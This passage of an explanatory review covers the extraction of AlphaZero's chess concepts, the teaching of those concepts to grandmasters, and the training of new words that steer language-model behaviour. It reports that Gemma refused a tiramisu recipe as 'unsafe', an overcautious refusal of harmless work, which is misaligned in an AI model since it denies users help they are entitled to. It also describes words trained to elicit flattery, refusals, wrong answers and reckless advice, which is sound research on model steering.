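However, the rank of the inputs is a poor measure of variety, because it mostly doesn't reflect how pieces combine. Suppose there are only two pieces. One set of games contains a position with only the first piece, written (1, 0), and a position with only the second, (0, 1). Another set also contains a position with both, (1, 1). Both sets have an input rank of 2. Now suppose a layer copies these two numbers and appends a third, which is 1 only when both pieces are present. The smaller set's activations are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which have rank 2. The larger set also has (1, 1, 1), so its activations have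 rank 3. The extra combination of pieces raises the layer's rank without changing the input rank. The same could be true of AlphaZero's games.

AlphaZero trained on its own games, so its late layers may also distinguish more finely among the positions it usually reaches than among those humans reach. For both reasons, the rank comparison suggests that AlphaZero's games differ from human games, but not necessarily that they contain ideas people lack.

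### The novelty filter

The rank comparison applies to a whole layer. To assess a single concept, the researchers test whether they can rebuild its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's games or from human games. They use singular value decomposition to extract directions from each set of activations, then approximate the concept vector as closely as possible with the first k directions from each set separately. The novelty score is the squared error with the human directions minus the squared error with AlphaZero's.

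For example, suppose a concept vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and k is 2. The directions from AlphaZero's games are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which rebuild the vector perfectly. The directions from human games are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The closest they can get is (0.6, 0, 0), which leaves a squared error of 0.8², or 0.64. The novelty score is therefore 0.64.

The researchers repeat the calculation for various values of k, each time using k directions from each set of games. Using every available direction would favour AlphaZero's games, which have more of them. They keep a concept only if AlphaZero's directions do better at every value of k tested, which removes 27.1 per cent of the concepts that passed the teachability filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and about 17 would pass both.

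The novelty filter is much more lenient than the other, and it may be too lenient. The concept vectors come from positions in AlphaZero's games and from AlphaZero's plans, so activations from its games might well reconstruct them better than activations from human games, even when the underlying idea is familiar. A useful check would be to count how many vectors for well-known concepts, extracted from the same positions, also pass the filter.

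A more basic difficulty is that the score compares games rather than players' knowledge, so a plan that players know but rarely choose could look new. Grandmasters may understand a plan but avoid it because it is risky, takes too long to calculate or doesn't suit the opponent. Schut and colleagues suggest that humans play competitively, exploiting an opponent's weaknesses or lack of time, whereas AlphaZero learned to play the best move.

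The score can also err in the opposite direction, by counting an idea as present in human games when the players never had it in mind. The researchers record how AlphaZero represents the positions that human players reached, not what the players were thinking. A grandmaster may reach a position for ordinary reasons, or by accident, and AlphaZero's activations for that position may still contain an idea the grandmaster didn't see.

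Schut and colleagues scored novelty numerically because human judgments of it are subjective. A complex chess idea nearly always resembles something known, such as a sacrifice or a long-term weakness, and any description of it has to use existing words. They argue that a concept can still be new in how it applies to particular arrangements of pieces. That is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than having found concepts that only machines have, because many of the surviving concepts may be new uses of known ideas.

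### What the search leaves out

The method looks for one vector per plan, although a plan may have several reasons. Suppose that the preferred rollout is better for both the king and the pawns, and that each advantage raises a different number by 1. The difference between the rollouts is then (1, 1). With a margin of 1, the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all satisfy the condition and have the same L1 norm. The optimiser can return a vector for the king's safety, the pawns or a mixture of the two, and nothing in the calculation identifies AlphaZero's actual reason. More comparisons narrow the choice, but only if some of them include one advantage without the other.

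The method assumes that concepts are directions, and it searches only late layers. Leela's failed puzzles are a reason to search earlier layers too, because some solutions appear in intermediate layers and disappear before the output. In 63.4 per cent of these puzzles, the solution survived until the last part of the final layer, so a search of late layers might still find many of the ideas involved.

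The filters also discard many concepts, both those that an earlier version of AlphaZero cannot learn and those that human games already seem to contain. This makes sense for teaching grandmasters, but less sense for finding everything that could go wrong.

The surviving vectors still have no names, so the researchers tried to get some idea of their meaning by building a graph that links them to labelled human concepts, based on how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. One surviving concept was positively linked to White's space, the amount of the board that White controls, and to recapturing pieces. This fits plans that gain space and later win material back. Many ordinary chess plans do that too, so the links give some context but don't show what distinguishes this concept from others.

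Outsiders cannot rerun the search because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. Schut and colleagues did publish the prototypes they used with the four grandmasters, who all solved a larger share of the puzzles after their lessons. Other players can study these selected puzzles, but they can't see what the filters rejected or test how the results depend on the unstated rule for setting the vector's size.

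### Open alternatives

A few researchers have tried similar comparisons on programs that anyone can download. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) compared preferred and inferior rollouts in Leela Chess Zero and released the code. Poupart used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation using a few features from a large learned list. Some of the features were meant to capture what the two rollouts have in common, and the rest to capture how they differ.

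The separation hardly worked. Poupart trained a linear probe to tell from the features whether a position came from a preferred or an inferior rollout. The probe's score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.566 with the features meant to distinguish the rollouts. Guessing would score about 0.5 if the two kinds of position were equally common. The features meant to capture what the rollouts share scored 0.537, almost as high. Some hand-picked features seemed to have clear meanings, but these were familiar, such as protecting a piece or threatening with a rook.

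Poupart's result suggests that all good plans share no simple pattern in the activations, or at least none that this autoencoder preserved. It does not directly test Schut and colleagues' method, because Poupart's probe had to recognise a preferred line in any position, whereas they solve a new problem for each plan, so each plan can be good for a different reason.

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, compare lines of play without looking inside the program. They use Stockfish to generate positions that follow a good move and positions that follow a weaker one, then look for a motif, written as short Python code, that is true of the first set and false of the second. A language model proposes general motifs one at a time, and the method, BinProp, keeps those that occur more often in winning positions than in losing ones and don't overlap too much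 with the others. It then picks the motifs that best fit the particular move.

Press and Golubev's test includes a check that would also be useful for concept vectors. In one example, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the good positions from the bad ones but has little to do with why they are good. To catch such motifs, Press and Golubev take a good line and replace one of its later moves with a weaker one that loses the advantage. If the motif still holds, it fails the test. Schut and colleagues use similar positions, from their later-branching rollouts, to construct the vector, whereas Press and Golubev keep theirs hidden until the test.

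Most explanations fail this test. For each of 100 starting positions, Press and Golubev measured a motif's accuracy on unseen good positions, unseen bad positions and these near misses, and took the lowest of the three as its score. Eight language models had average scores between 0.031 and 0.173 when asked directly for motifs, and between 0.174 and 0.296 with BinProp. A commentary system that uses 21 concept probes on Leela, which Press and Golubev call the closest reproducible earlier method, scored 0.051. These results suggest that explanations that fit a handful of examples are easy to find but often wrong, and a vector fitted to a few rollouts could be wrong for the same reason.

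Anyone can read BinProp's motifs, but they are limited to what a language model can write down. Many are standard ideas, such as being ahead in material or having two bishops against one. A few are odd, such as a rule that counts only the pieces inside a rectangle in the middle of the board. Press and Golubev do not claim that Stockfish reasons in these terms. Schut and colleagues' vectors come from AlphaZero's activations and do not have to be expressible in words, but people can study them only through the positions they pick out.

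## Teaching the extracted concepts to grandmasters

The extracted concepts had no names, so Schut and colleagues taught them by example to four of the world's best chess players. The preprint's acknowledgements identify them as Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion; Dommaraju Gukesh, who later won the world title in December 2024; Hou Yifan, a former women's world champion; and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who has been world champion in blitz, the fast form of the game. The scores are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell which belong to Kramnik, who already knew AlphaZero's style from studying its games for the earlier probing study.

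### The lesson

The players worked at home, in their own time. In the first phase they had two hours to solve four puzzles for each concept. Three players had three concepts each (12 puzzles), and the fourth had four (16 puzzles). Each puzzle was a prototype, and the correct answer was the move AlphaZero chose. The players wrote down their move, or a ranking of several, and their thoughts. Schut and colleagues warned them that a position might be better, equal or worse for the side to move, and might call for exact calculation or only a general plan.

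In the second phase, the players had an hour to go through the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, which showed the line it had searched most and a few alternatives in chess notation. In the third phase, they had two hours for new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers had divided each concept's puzzles at random between the first and third phases.

No one gave the players a label or description of any concept. They had to work out what the puzzles had in common, with about ten minutes for each puzzle and five for each solution, or less for the player with 16. If a player found AlphaZero's move but gave the wrong reasons for it, the researchers marked the answer wrong.

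### The scores

All four players solved a larger share of the puzzles after the lesson.

| Player | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

Schut and colleagues report the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be correct for 7 out of 16 but not for 7 out of 15.

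The four players studied 13 concepts in total. Scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The players solved 11 more puzzles after the lesson than before it, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept.

The published standard error of that average is 0.12. A standard error estimates how far an average would typically move by chance if someone repeated the study, so this one would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But 0.12 cannot be right if each change is a whole number of puzzles. The 13 changes must add up to 11, with eight above zero, three at zero and two below. The least scattered set that fits is five gains of 2, three gains of 1, three zeros and two losses of 1. Its standard deviation is 1.14, and dividing by the square root of 13 gives a standard error of 0.32, the smallest possible.

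With a standard error of 0.32, the average gain is 2.7 standard errors above zero. That would still pass the usual test of statistical significance, but a more scattered set of changes might not. A cruder calculation counts only the direction of each change. Results changed on ten concepts and improved on eight of them, and a fair coin tossed ten times gives eight or more heads about 5 per cent of the time. So the players probably improved, but the evidence is much weaker than the published standard error suggests. The calculation also treats the 13 concepts as independent, although they come from only four people.

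### A bishop move that provokes a weakness

One puzzle from the first phase shows the kind of difficulty the players faced. White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that brings a new piece into play and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moves the same bishop two squares further along the diagonal, to g5. This invites Black to attack the bishop by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. If Black does so, the bishop retreats to e3.

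White has now reached the grandmaster's position, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. In effect, Black has had a free move, which normally helps, but this one weakens the pawns that will shelter Black's king.

The difference matters in a line that begins with Black castling, which puts the king behind those pawns. After an exchange of knights, White's queen takes a pawn in the centre, and Black's remaining knight moves away, exposing the queen to attack from a bishop. White ignores the threat and captures the knight. Black takes the queen and White takes the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up 9 points of material for 6, and has no immediate attack. White continues bringing pieces into play. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better in this line with Black's pawn on h6 and lost with the pawn on h7.

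The queen sacrifice is only one branch of the analysis. In the line AlphaZero searched most, Black exchanges knights before pushing the pawn, both queens stay on the board, and White is slightly better. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and added that the pawn on h6 would give White's pawns a target.

This player solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two afterwards. In one of those two, White's bishop threatens a pawn so that a black rook has to defend it passively, and White then starts to play on the other side of the board. In the other, a move by Black's bishop discourages White from advancing a pawn. Schut and colleagues describe the shared idea as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, and using tactical threats to serve long-term aims. That would describe a great deal of good chess, and they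 admit in the published article that the common thread may not be obvious.

### A concept that did not take

Another concept seems to involve accepting a loss of material in return for space and active pieces. In the first phase, one grandmaster studied a position where White was a pawn down and found AlphaZero's move, a pawn push in front of White's king. The grandmaster understood the general plan but missed a queen move that was part of it.

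After the lesson, the same player faced a position in which AlphaZero advances a pawn on the edge of the board instead of winning back material. The player considered the advance but rejected it because Black could then move the rook to c5 and keep the extra material. AlphaZero allows this and keeps pushing the pawn because it rates the rook as badly placed on c5. Schut and colleagues conclude that the player had not learned the concept, which may be inherently difficult or take more examples to learn.

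A grandmaster's score more likely dropped because the later puzzles happened to be harder for that player than because an hour with AlphaZero's analysis made them forget something. But the same luck could also raise a score, and with four puzzles per concept in each phase, a single puzzle moves the score by 25 points. Dividing the puzzles randomly prevents a consistent bias towards the third phase, but chance can still have a large effect on the scores.

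### Other reasons the scores could rise

Unlike the student networks, the grandmasters had no comparison group. Recruiting four more players of this strength would be difficult, but each player could have served as their own control. The players studied different concepts, so the researchers could have added a few puzzles on another player's concepts to the third phase. If a player improved just as much on those, they would have learned something more general than the concepts they were taught.

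Pilot experiments for *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* show why such a comparison matters. The best strategy in the task involved accepting a loss that a short-sighted player would avoid. In one pilot, most participants learned this strategy and could reproduce it, but some people who learned only on their own under the same design used it too. The researchers counted that pilot as a failure because they wanted a strategy that almost nobody would discover alone. Without a similar comparison group of grandmasters, nobody knows how many of the 11 extra puzzles the grandmasters would have solved after an hour with any strong analysis, or after just a first round of practice.

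Schut and colleagues note that the lesson may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general. They reply that top players already look for such moves and are arguably harder to prime than weaker ones. That is plausible, but the second phase also showed the players what kind of answer would count as correct. In one puzzle, a grandmaster sacrificed a bishop to attack the king, where AlphaZero made a quiet pawn move to f3. The player admitted to "getting addicted to more forced attacking lines". Anyone who noticed that AlphaZero tends to play the slow move could score better on the next set without learning a particular concept.

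Near misses, which Press and Golubev used to catch bad explanations, could also test for this. The third phase could include positions that resemble a concept's prototypes but in which the unusual move is a mistake. A player who had merely become fond of unusual moves would still play it, while one who had learned the concept should avoid it.

Another problem is that the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, so a higher score could mean that a player had become better at predicting AlphaZero without playing any better. Schut and colleagues did not remove puzzles in which several moves were about equally good, because AlphaZero's estimates are noisy and a filter would have left mostly tactical positions. Some equally good answers may therefore have counted as wrong. In one endgame, AlphaZero forces an immediate draw by pushing a pawn to g4. The grandmaster objected that other moves carried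 no risk and gave a human opponent chances to go wrong, and called AlphaZero's choice "practically definitely a wrong move". The researchers themselves list another puzzle, a drawn position with many reasonable moves, as a shortcoming of their method.

Players may also have learned more than their scores show. In the third phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. Schut and colleagues call this overthinking and suspect that players fell back on familiar strategies even when they had learned the concept. In a later pilot for *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, 3 of 10 participants similarly understood the strategy but struggled to carry it out. Still, the players who considered AlphaZero's move and rejected it may simply have thought it was worse.

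An independent engine such as Stockfish could settle some of this by rating the moves the players chose before and after the lesson. Outsiders cannot run that check because the researchers are withholding the players' individual answers for privacy.

### New concepts or new combinations

Even if the grandmasters learned something specific, it may not have been new to chess. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that human players also use bishop moves to provoke pawn weaknesses. Players have also long known about giving up a queen for lasting advantages, though they rarely do it. The grandmasters described some ideas as "something new" and "not natural", but the player who had wanted to sacrifice the bishop judged AlphaZero's quiet alternative strong and still within the "human perspective".

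Schut and colleagues answer that the novelty lies in how AlphaZero combines known ideas and where it applies them. Human players learn rules for the opening, such as controlling the centre, developing the pieces and bringing the king to safety, and these rules influence which ideas they consider. AlphaZero never learned these rules. It gives less weight to material, switches readily from one side of the board to the other and does not prioritise finishing a game quickly, so it may use a familiar idea in positions where a trained player would not consider it.

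A combination of old ideas can still be a concept by the study's definition, but the study doesn't establish that the players learned the combination as a unit. They might have already known every part and only become more willing to consider it. One way to test this would be to train some players on ordinary puzzles about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing material for position, and others on AlphaZero's prototypes. If both groups then did equally well on new prototypes, the ordinary ideas would be enough to explain the improvement.

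Strong players' comments are an unreliable guide to such questions. Press and Golubev showed 15 titled players pairs of explanations for why one side stood better, without revealing which method had produced each one. When two players judged the same pair, they chose the same explanation only 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The players preferred the explanations from BinProp, the motif-finding method, in 60 per cent of 232 choices, which is too close to an even split to be conclusive.

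### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Records of professional play offer far larger samples than four grandmasters. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by Go professionals from 1950 to 2021. They looked at the first 60 moves of each game and had KataGo choose a move in every position. If KataGo's move gave a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's gave 52 per cent, the player's move scored 100 − 3, or 97.

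The scores changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017. Players also began to depart earlier from sequences played in previous games. In each game, the researchers identified the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in their records. Before 2016, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points, because novel moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

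This pattern might arise because players had absorbed a program's ideas or because they had memorised its moves, so Shin and colleagues ran several checks. When they removed the roughly 40 per cent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the quality of the remaining moves still improved. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although by move 21, 99 per cent of games no longer match any earlier game. It rose even in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer apply. Finally, they added 600,000 computer moves to the records as if these had come before AlphaGo, so that moves copied from a program would no longer count as novel, and the increase in novelty hardly changed.

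These checks make it very unlikely that players only recited whole sequences, but they are less effective at ruling out memorisation of smaller patterns. Go openings consist largely of local exchanges in the corners, and a player can reuse a memorised exchange even when the whole-board position is new. A player may also have memorised a move that differs from KataGo's first choice, because it was KataGo's second choice or the first choice of another program the player trained with. Shin and colleagues conclude only that memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, and leave open how the programs improved human play.

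Other Go studies don't separate the two explanations either. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that humans and programs have chosen the same move much more often since 2017, and suggests that people copy the programs' solutions and keep using them. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) reports that observing an AI's reasoning process seems to improve human decisions, which supports showing the grandmasters AlphaZero's lines as well as its moves. The best evidence that the programs caused the improvement comes from Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to a new open-source program. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) recounts that they did not improve significantly, while their peers did. But the peers could have used the program to memorise moves as well as to pick up ideas.

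### Elite chess after AlphaZero

It isn't even clear that neural networks improved the best chess players' moves. Bilalic and Vaci (2024), in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, analysed 2.8 million decisions and reported that adult elite players had gained considerably from neural-network engines in the late 2010s. Their later study with Graf, published the same year, covered 11.6 million decisions and did not confirm this.

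The fuller study followed the top 20 players of each year from 1985 to 2021, along with the top 20 under age 20 and the top 20 over 65. It compared their moves with Stockfish's. The best players improved gradually over the decades, with no jump when the new engines arrived. Their play got considerably worse in 2020 and 2021, which Bilalić and colleagues tentatively attribute to faster games and playing from home during the pandemic.

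The contrast with Go may exist because top chess players had already been learning from superior machines for years. Conventional chess engines were rated at about 3050 when the best humans were at about 2850. In Go, the best program before AlphaGo was rated at about 2000 and the best human at almost 4000, so the new programs were the first that a professional could learn much from.

Bilalić and colleagues left out the first ten moves of each game because elite players tend to know them by heart. That removes only some of the memorised moves, since preparation at this level often goes much deeper. Averaging over all the remaining moves is also a poor way to detect a new idea. In 2019 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, called AlphaZero his "hero" and said his playing style had become very different. He had begun to favour active pieces over material, much as AlphaZero does, and went 125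 games without a loss. Yet by the study's measures, his moves in 2018 and 2019 were no better than at his peak in the early 2010s. Carlsen may well have learned a concept from AlphaZero that did not show up in the averages. A player could also raise the averages by memorising an engine's moves without learning any concept.

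## Training new words to stand for concepts in language models

The grandmasters learned concepts from examples, without names for them. In a February 2025 position paper, Hewitt and colleagues treat interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, as a communication problem. People coin a word when they lack a shared one, and Hewitt and colleagues propose doing the same between people and language models. Some of these new words, or neologisms, would convey human concepts to a model, and others would let people refer to the model's concepts.

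New words should also make researchers less likely to read their own ideas into a network. Hewitt and colleagues would rename the "sentiment neuron" sentiment_M, with M for machine, so that nobody confuses its concept with the human one. They suspect that the same bias affects safety research, and argue that if researchers had already found a model's concept of safety, safety teams at the leading companies would be using it. But a subscript does little to prevent this bias, because a reader who sees sentiment_M still thinks of sentiment.

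They also argue that useful words are neither too detailed nor too general. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would almost never be useful, and "thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little. Words that survive in a language, such as "doomscroll", tend to fall somewhere in between. As explanations of a network, a complete record of its calculations is too detailed, and a test that looks only at its outputs is too general.

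### Whether existing words are enough

Hewitt and colleagues argue that a new word is useful even if existing words can always describe the concept, because a single word is quicker to use and easier to combine with others. They illustrate this with "house" and "houseboat". This is their reply to the objection that people can already describe anything with enough words, so researchers need a method for translating machine concepts into plain language, and that nobody understands a concept nobody can describe. They also doubt that human and machine concepts will converge as models grow.

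That reply is a large concession, because if a long description is always available, existing vocabulary is enough for understanding and new words only make the work easier. Experiments are needed to measure how much easier they make it.

Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, tested whether a rule's name or its description helps language models more. They gave several open models three worked examples of XOR, a logical operation that returns 1 when two bits differ, and asked them to solve another. Adding the word "XOR" to the prompt improved accuracy substantially more than adding a description of the rule. With the opposite operation, XNOR, neither the name nor the description helped. "XOR" appears about 15 times as often as "XNOR" in recent text, so the models had presumably learned much more about how people use it. A name can therefore help more than a definition,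 but only if the model has seen the name in use. A model has never seen a newly coined word in use, so it has to learn the word through training.

### How neologism learning works

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues published the first in-depth test of such training in October 2025, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes. Neologism learning adds one token to the vocabulary and trains only that token's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

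A training prompt might be "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~flattery answer", where ~flattery is the new token. The label is only for the researchers, since the network receives the token's embedding rather than its letters. Each prompt comes with a chosen answer that shows the concept and a rejected answer typical of the model's ordinary behaviour.

Let c be the amount by which the chosen answer's log probability has risen since training began, and r the same for the rejected answer. Training minimises

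−log σ(β(c − r)) − log σ(βc)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The first term falls as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. That could happen even while both became less likely, so the second term rewards a rise in the chosen answer itself. This is the usual form of the loss, which is called APO-up. The paper prints one sign differently, apparently by mistake.

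Hewitt and colleagues tested seven simple concepts on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. For each concept, a stronger model wrote three chosen answers to each of 700 questions. The new word's embedding started as a copy of the embedding for "accurate" or "single", words with no obvious connection to the concept. They then tested the trained word on 100 other questions.

They scored each word by how much of the gap it closed between Gemma's ordinary answers and the training answers. For the single-sentence concept, for example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training answers averaged 1.2. A prompt that brings the average down to 7.0 closes (42.9 − 7.0) / (42.9 − 1.2), or 86 per cent of the gap. The table also includes scores for Gemma's own descriptions of each word.

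| Concept | New word (%) | Long description (%) | First synonym (%) | Best synonym (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | −1 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 36 | 58 |
| Single sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 17 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 23 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 13 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 25 | 39 |

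The new words closed 92 per cent of the gap on average, and only the word for long answers did badly. The average was 70 per cent with a simpler loss that just made the chosen answers more probable.

A trained word may matter less for stronger models. For five of the concepts, Hewitt and colleagues defined the word with ten examples in the prompt instead of training it. This closed 46 per cent of the gap for Gemma but 96 per cent for the larger Gemini-2.5-Flash.

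### Asking a model what its new word means

Training never includes a definition of the new word, but researchers can ask the model for one, which Hewitt and colleagues call a self-verbalization. When asked about a word trained to produce wrong answers, Gemma described those answers as "like a digital shrug, a refusal to engage fully with the question".

Such a description could be invented, so the researchers test it with what they call plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word in the prompt with the model's description and measure whether the answers change in the same way. Long descriptions closed 83 per cent of the gap on average, and the first synonyms closed 25 per cent. Much of that 25 per cent comes from one very good synonym, "statement" for the single-sentence word, and the other six synonyms average 15 per cent.

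The poor synonyms may partly reflect the embeddings' starting values. The word for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The short-answer word started as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate".

The long descriptions did better, but Gemma had help writing them. It answered 12 questions about each word, and Gemini-2.5-Flash condensed the answers into a single instruction. The questions contained the new word, so Gemma's answers often displayed the behaviour as well as describing it. Its answers about the "like" word were full of "like", and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini copied this pattern from them. The 83 per cent therefore measures what a capable model can work out from Gemma's answers, not only how well Gemma can describe its own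 words.

Plug-in evaluation also checks only the effect the researchers chose to measure. The description of the wrong-answer word closed 127 per cent of the gap, more than the word itself did. The description was an instruction to reply with a random word or a random string of characters. The training answers were supposed to be factually wrong or fatally flawed rather than random, but gibberish also scores well as a wrong answer. A good score therefore shows that a description is enough to produce the effect, but not that it captures what the word means to the model.

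### The "lack" answer

The best-known self-verbalization came from an informal early experiment. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on single-sentence answers, then asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Its reply described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed matching synonyms, including "no", "lack", "absence" and "void", none of which means "brief". In a blog post, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt recalls that the team at first considered "lack" a negative result.

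They tried it anyway, and adding "Give me a lack answer" to the questions cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its recipe for tiramisu, after a short preamble, was "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had no trained word, and cut its median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Papernotes' *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, a summary of the ICLR 2026 version, adds that answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 went from 29 sentences to 5.5.

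Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that people see as unrelated to the trained word but that has a similar effect on models. "Lack" works on Gemini and GPT-5, so its effect doesn't depend on the trained embedding. Both models respond to it in the same way, presumably because of something they learned from similar text. Looking wrong isn't a good reason to reject a model's description, since only the plug-in test revealed that this one worked.

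But the concept behind "lack" is terseness, which people already have. Only the label is strange, and it may be less strange than it looks. "Lack" suggests that something is missing, so a person asked for a "lack answer" might well give a sparse one. The researchers relied on their own sense of the word and did not test other people's. Papernotes also reports that GPT-5 sometimes mentioned "laconic", so the model may have treated "lack" as a misspelling. Hewitt and colleagues had noted that the two words share no subword, but a model could still connect their spellings.

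As a synonym, "lack" closed about 65 per cent of the gap, while the ordinary word "statement" closed 86 per cent. Another candidate, "record", had no effect, so not every word in that position shortens the answer. Testing a few hundred random words would show how unusual "lack" is.

### Words for a model's own preferences

The researchers chose all seven concepts in advance and could describe each in a sentence. The experiments therefore show that people can use a new word to communicate a known concept to a model. Learning an unknown concept from a model this way is much harder, and Hewitt and colleagues made two attempts that came closer to doing so.

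For the position paper, researchers trained a new word to stand for Gemma's own idea of a good answer. They sampled several answers to each question, had Gemma score them, and used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. When prompts used the word to ask for an "extremely" good answer, Gemma gave the results an average score of 3.8 out of 5. When prompts asked for an "extremely not" good answer, the average was 3.2. In response to one of these negated prompts, Gemma refused to give a tiramisu recipe on the grounds that it could not provide unsafe ones. The word's training had included no negated prompts, but refusals were often among the answers that Gemma scored lowest. The word therefore revealed something about Gemma's preferences, though sorting the answers by score and reading the lowest-scoring ones would have revealed the same thing.

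In the later study, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word, "likely", for answers to which the stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. Nobody can say exactly what makes an answer more probable under Gemini, so "likely" is the closest of the trained words to a machine concept. They trained it together with words for short answers and for answers containing more numbers. Requests for a "likely" answer succeeded 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt contained five examples instead. When the prompts asked for all three properties at once, 67 per cent of answers still met the probability condition, compared with 24 per cent when the prompts used examples.

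However, the word may mostly mean "short". Asking only for a "short" answer produced likelier answers 72 per cent of the time, more often than the "likely" word did. Hewitt and colleagues argue that the model doesn't simply shorten its answers, because only 4 per cent were short when the prompt asked for a likely and numerical answer. But only 24 per cent of those answers were likelier, so the word lost most of its effect when the answers weren't short. That is still more than the 11 per cent from examples, so the word may also mean something besides "short". The paper gives long self-verbalizations for the seven simple concepts but not for this one, where a description would have been most informative.

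### Comparison with fine-tuning and plain instructions

Researchers more often change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning, which trains the model's weights or a set of added ones. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) compared new words with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. They tested both methods on Mistral 7B Instruct with two concepts: answers of under 50 words and answers suitable for young schoolchildren. Each word had 4,096 trainable numbers, and LoRA had 3,407,872. A pass through the short-answer data took 50 minutes for the word and 80 for LoRA.

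| Method | Gap closed, short answers (%) | Gap closed, answers for children (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New word | 95.5 | 69.2 |
| LoRA | −16.5 | 60.3 |
| Written instruction | 94.8 | 85.7 |
| Both new words together | 84.5 | 23.4 |

LoRA's negative score is misleading because the fine-tuned model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit, which raised the average. By the median, it closed 86.9 per cent of the gap. Park and colleagues also used the same settings for both methods without tuning them for LoRA, so the comparison doesn't show that new words are better in general.

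The written instruction is a more relevant comparison here because it tests whether existing words are enough. The instruction worked as well as the new word for short answers and worked better for answers for children. For concepts that people can already state, a new word has no clear advantage over a written instruction.

The last row is also evidence against the claim that new words combine easily. When a prompt contained both words, the one for children's answers lost most of its effect. This may be because Park and colleagues trained each word separately and always in the same sentence. In Hewitt and colleagues' study, words trained in a single sentence pattern scored 52 per cent on prompts that combined two concepts, and words trained in several patterns scored 76 per cent. A version that also limited the size of the embeddings scored only 54 per cent, so varying the sentences does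 not fully solve the problem.

Berthon and colleagues made new words combine better by training each one alongside other skills. Each "word" was a string of 20 new tokens that stood for a procedure, such as shifting the digits of a number to the right. When the training examples for the shifting word used only shifting, the model solved 46 per cent of problems that paired shifting with an unfamiliar operation. When the examples combined up to three operations, it solved 72 per cent. For another procedure, accuracy rose from 36 to 85 per cent. Words that the researchers had trained separately then worked together, both on digits and on short texts that had to use two forms of argument. So Hewitt and colleagues' argument about combination holds if a word's training is varied enough.

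### Words that models can use but not explain

Later work has found that a model may use a new word well and still describe it badly. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) trained new words for undesirable traits, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, on three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. Given the word for reckless sports advice, all three models could almost always tell whether an answer contained the trait and which of two answers contained more of it. Africa and Holmes then asked each model 90 times for a one-word meaning or synonym. Qwen's most common answer was "imbalance", though "risky" and "careless" also appeared. Gemma's most common answers were "understand" and "lied". OLMo's were "entity" and "object", which are close in meaning to "thing", the word whose embedding was the starting point for training.

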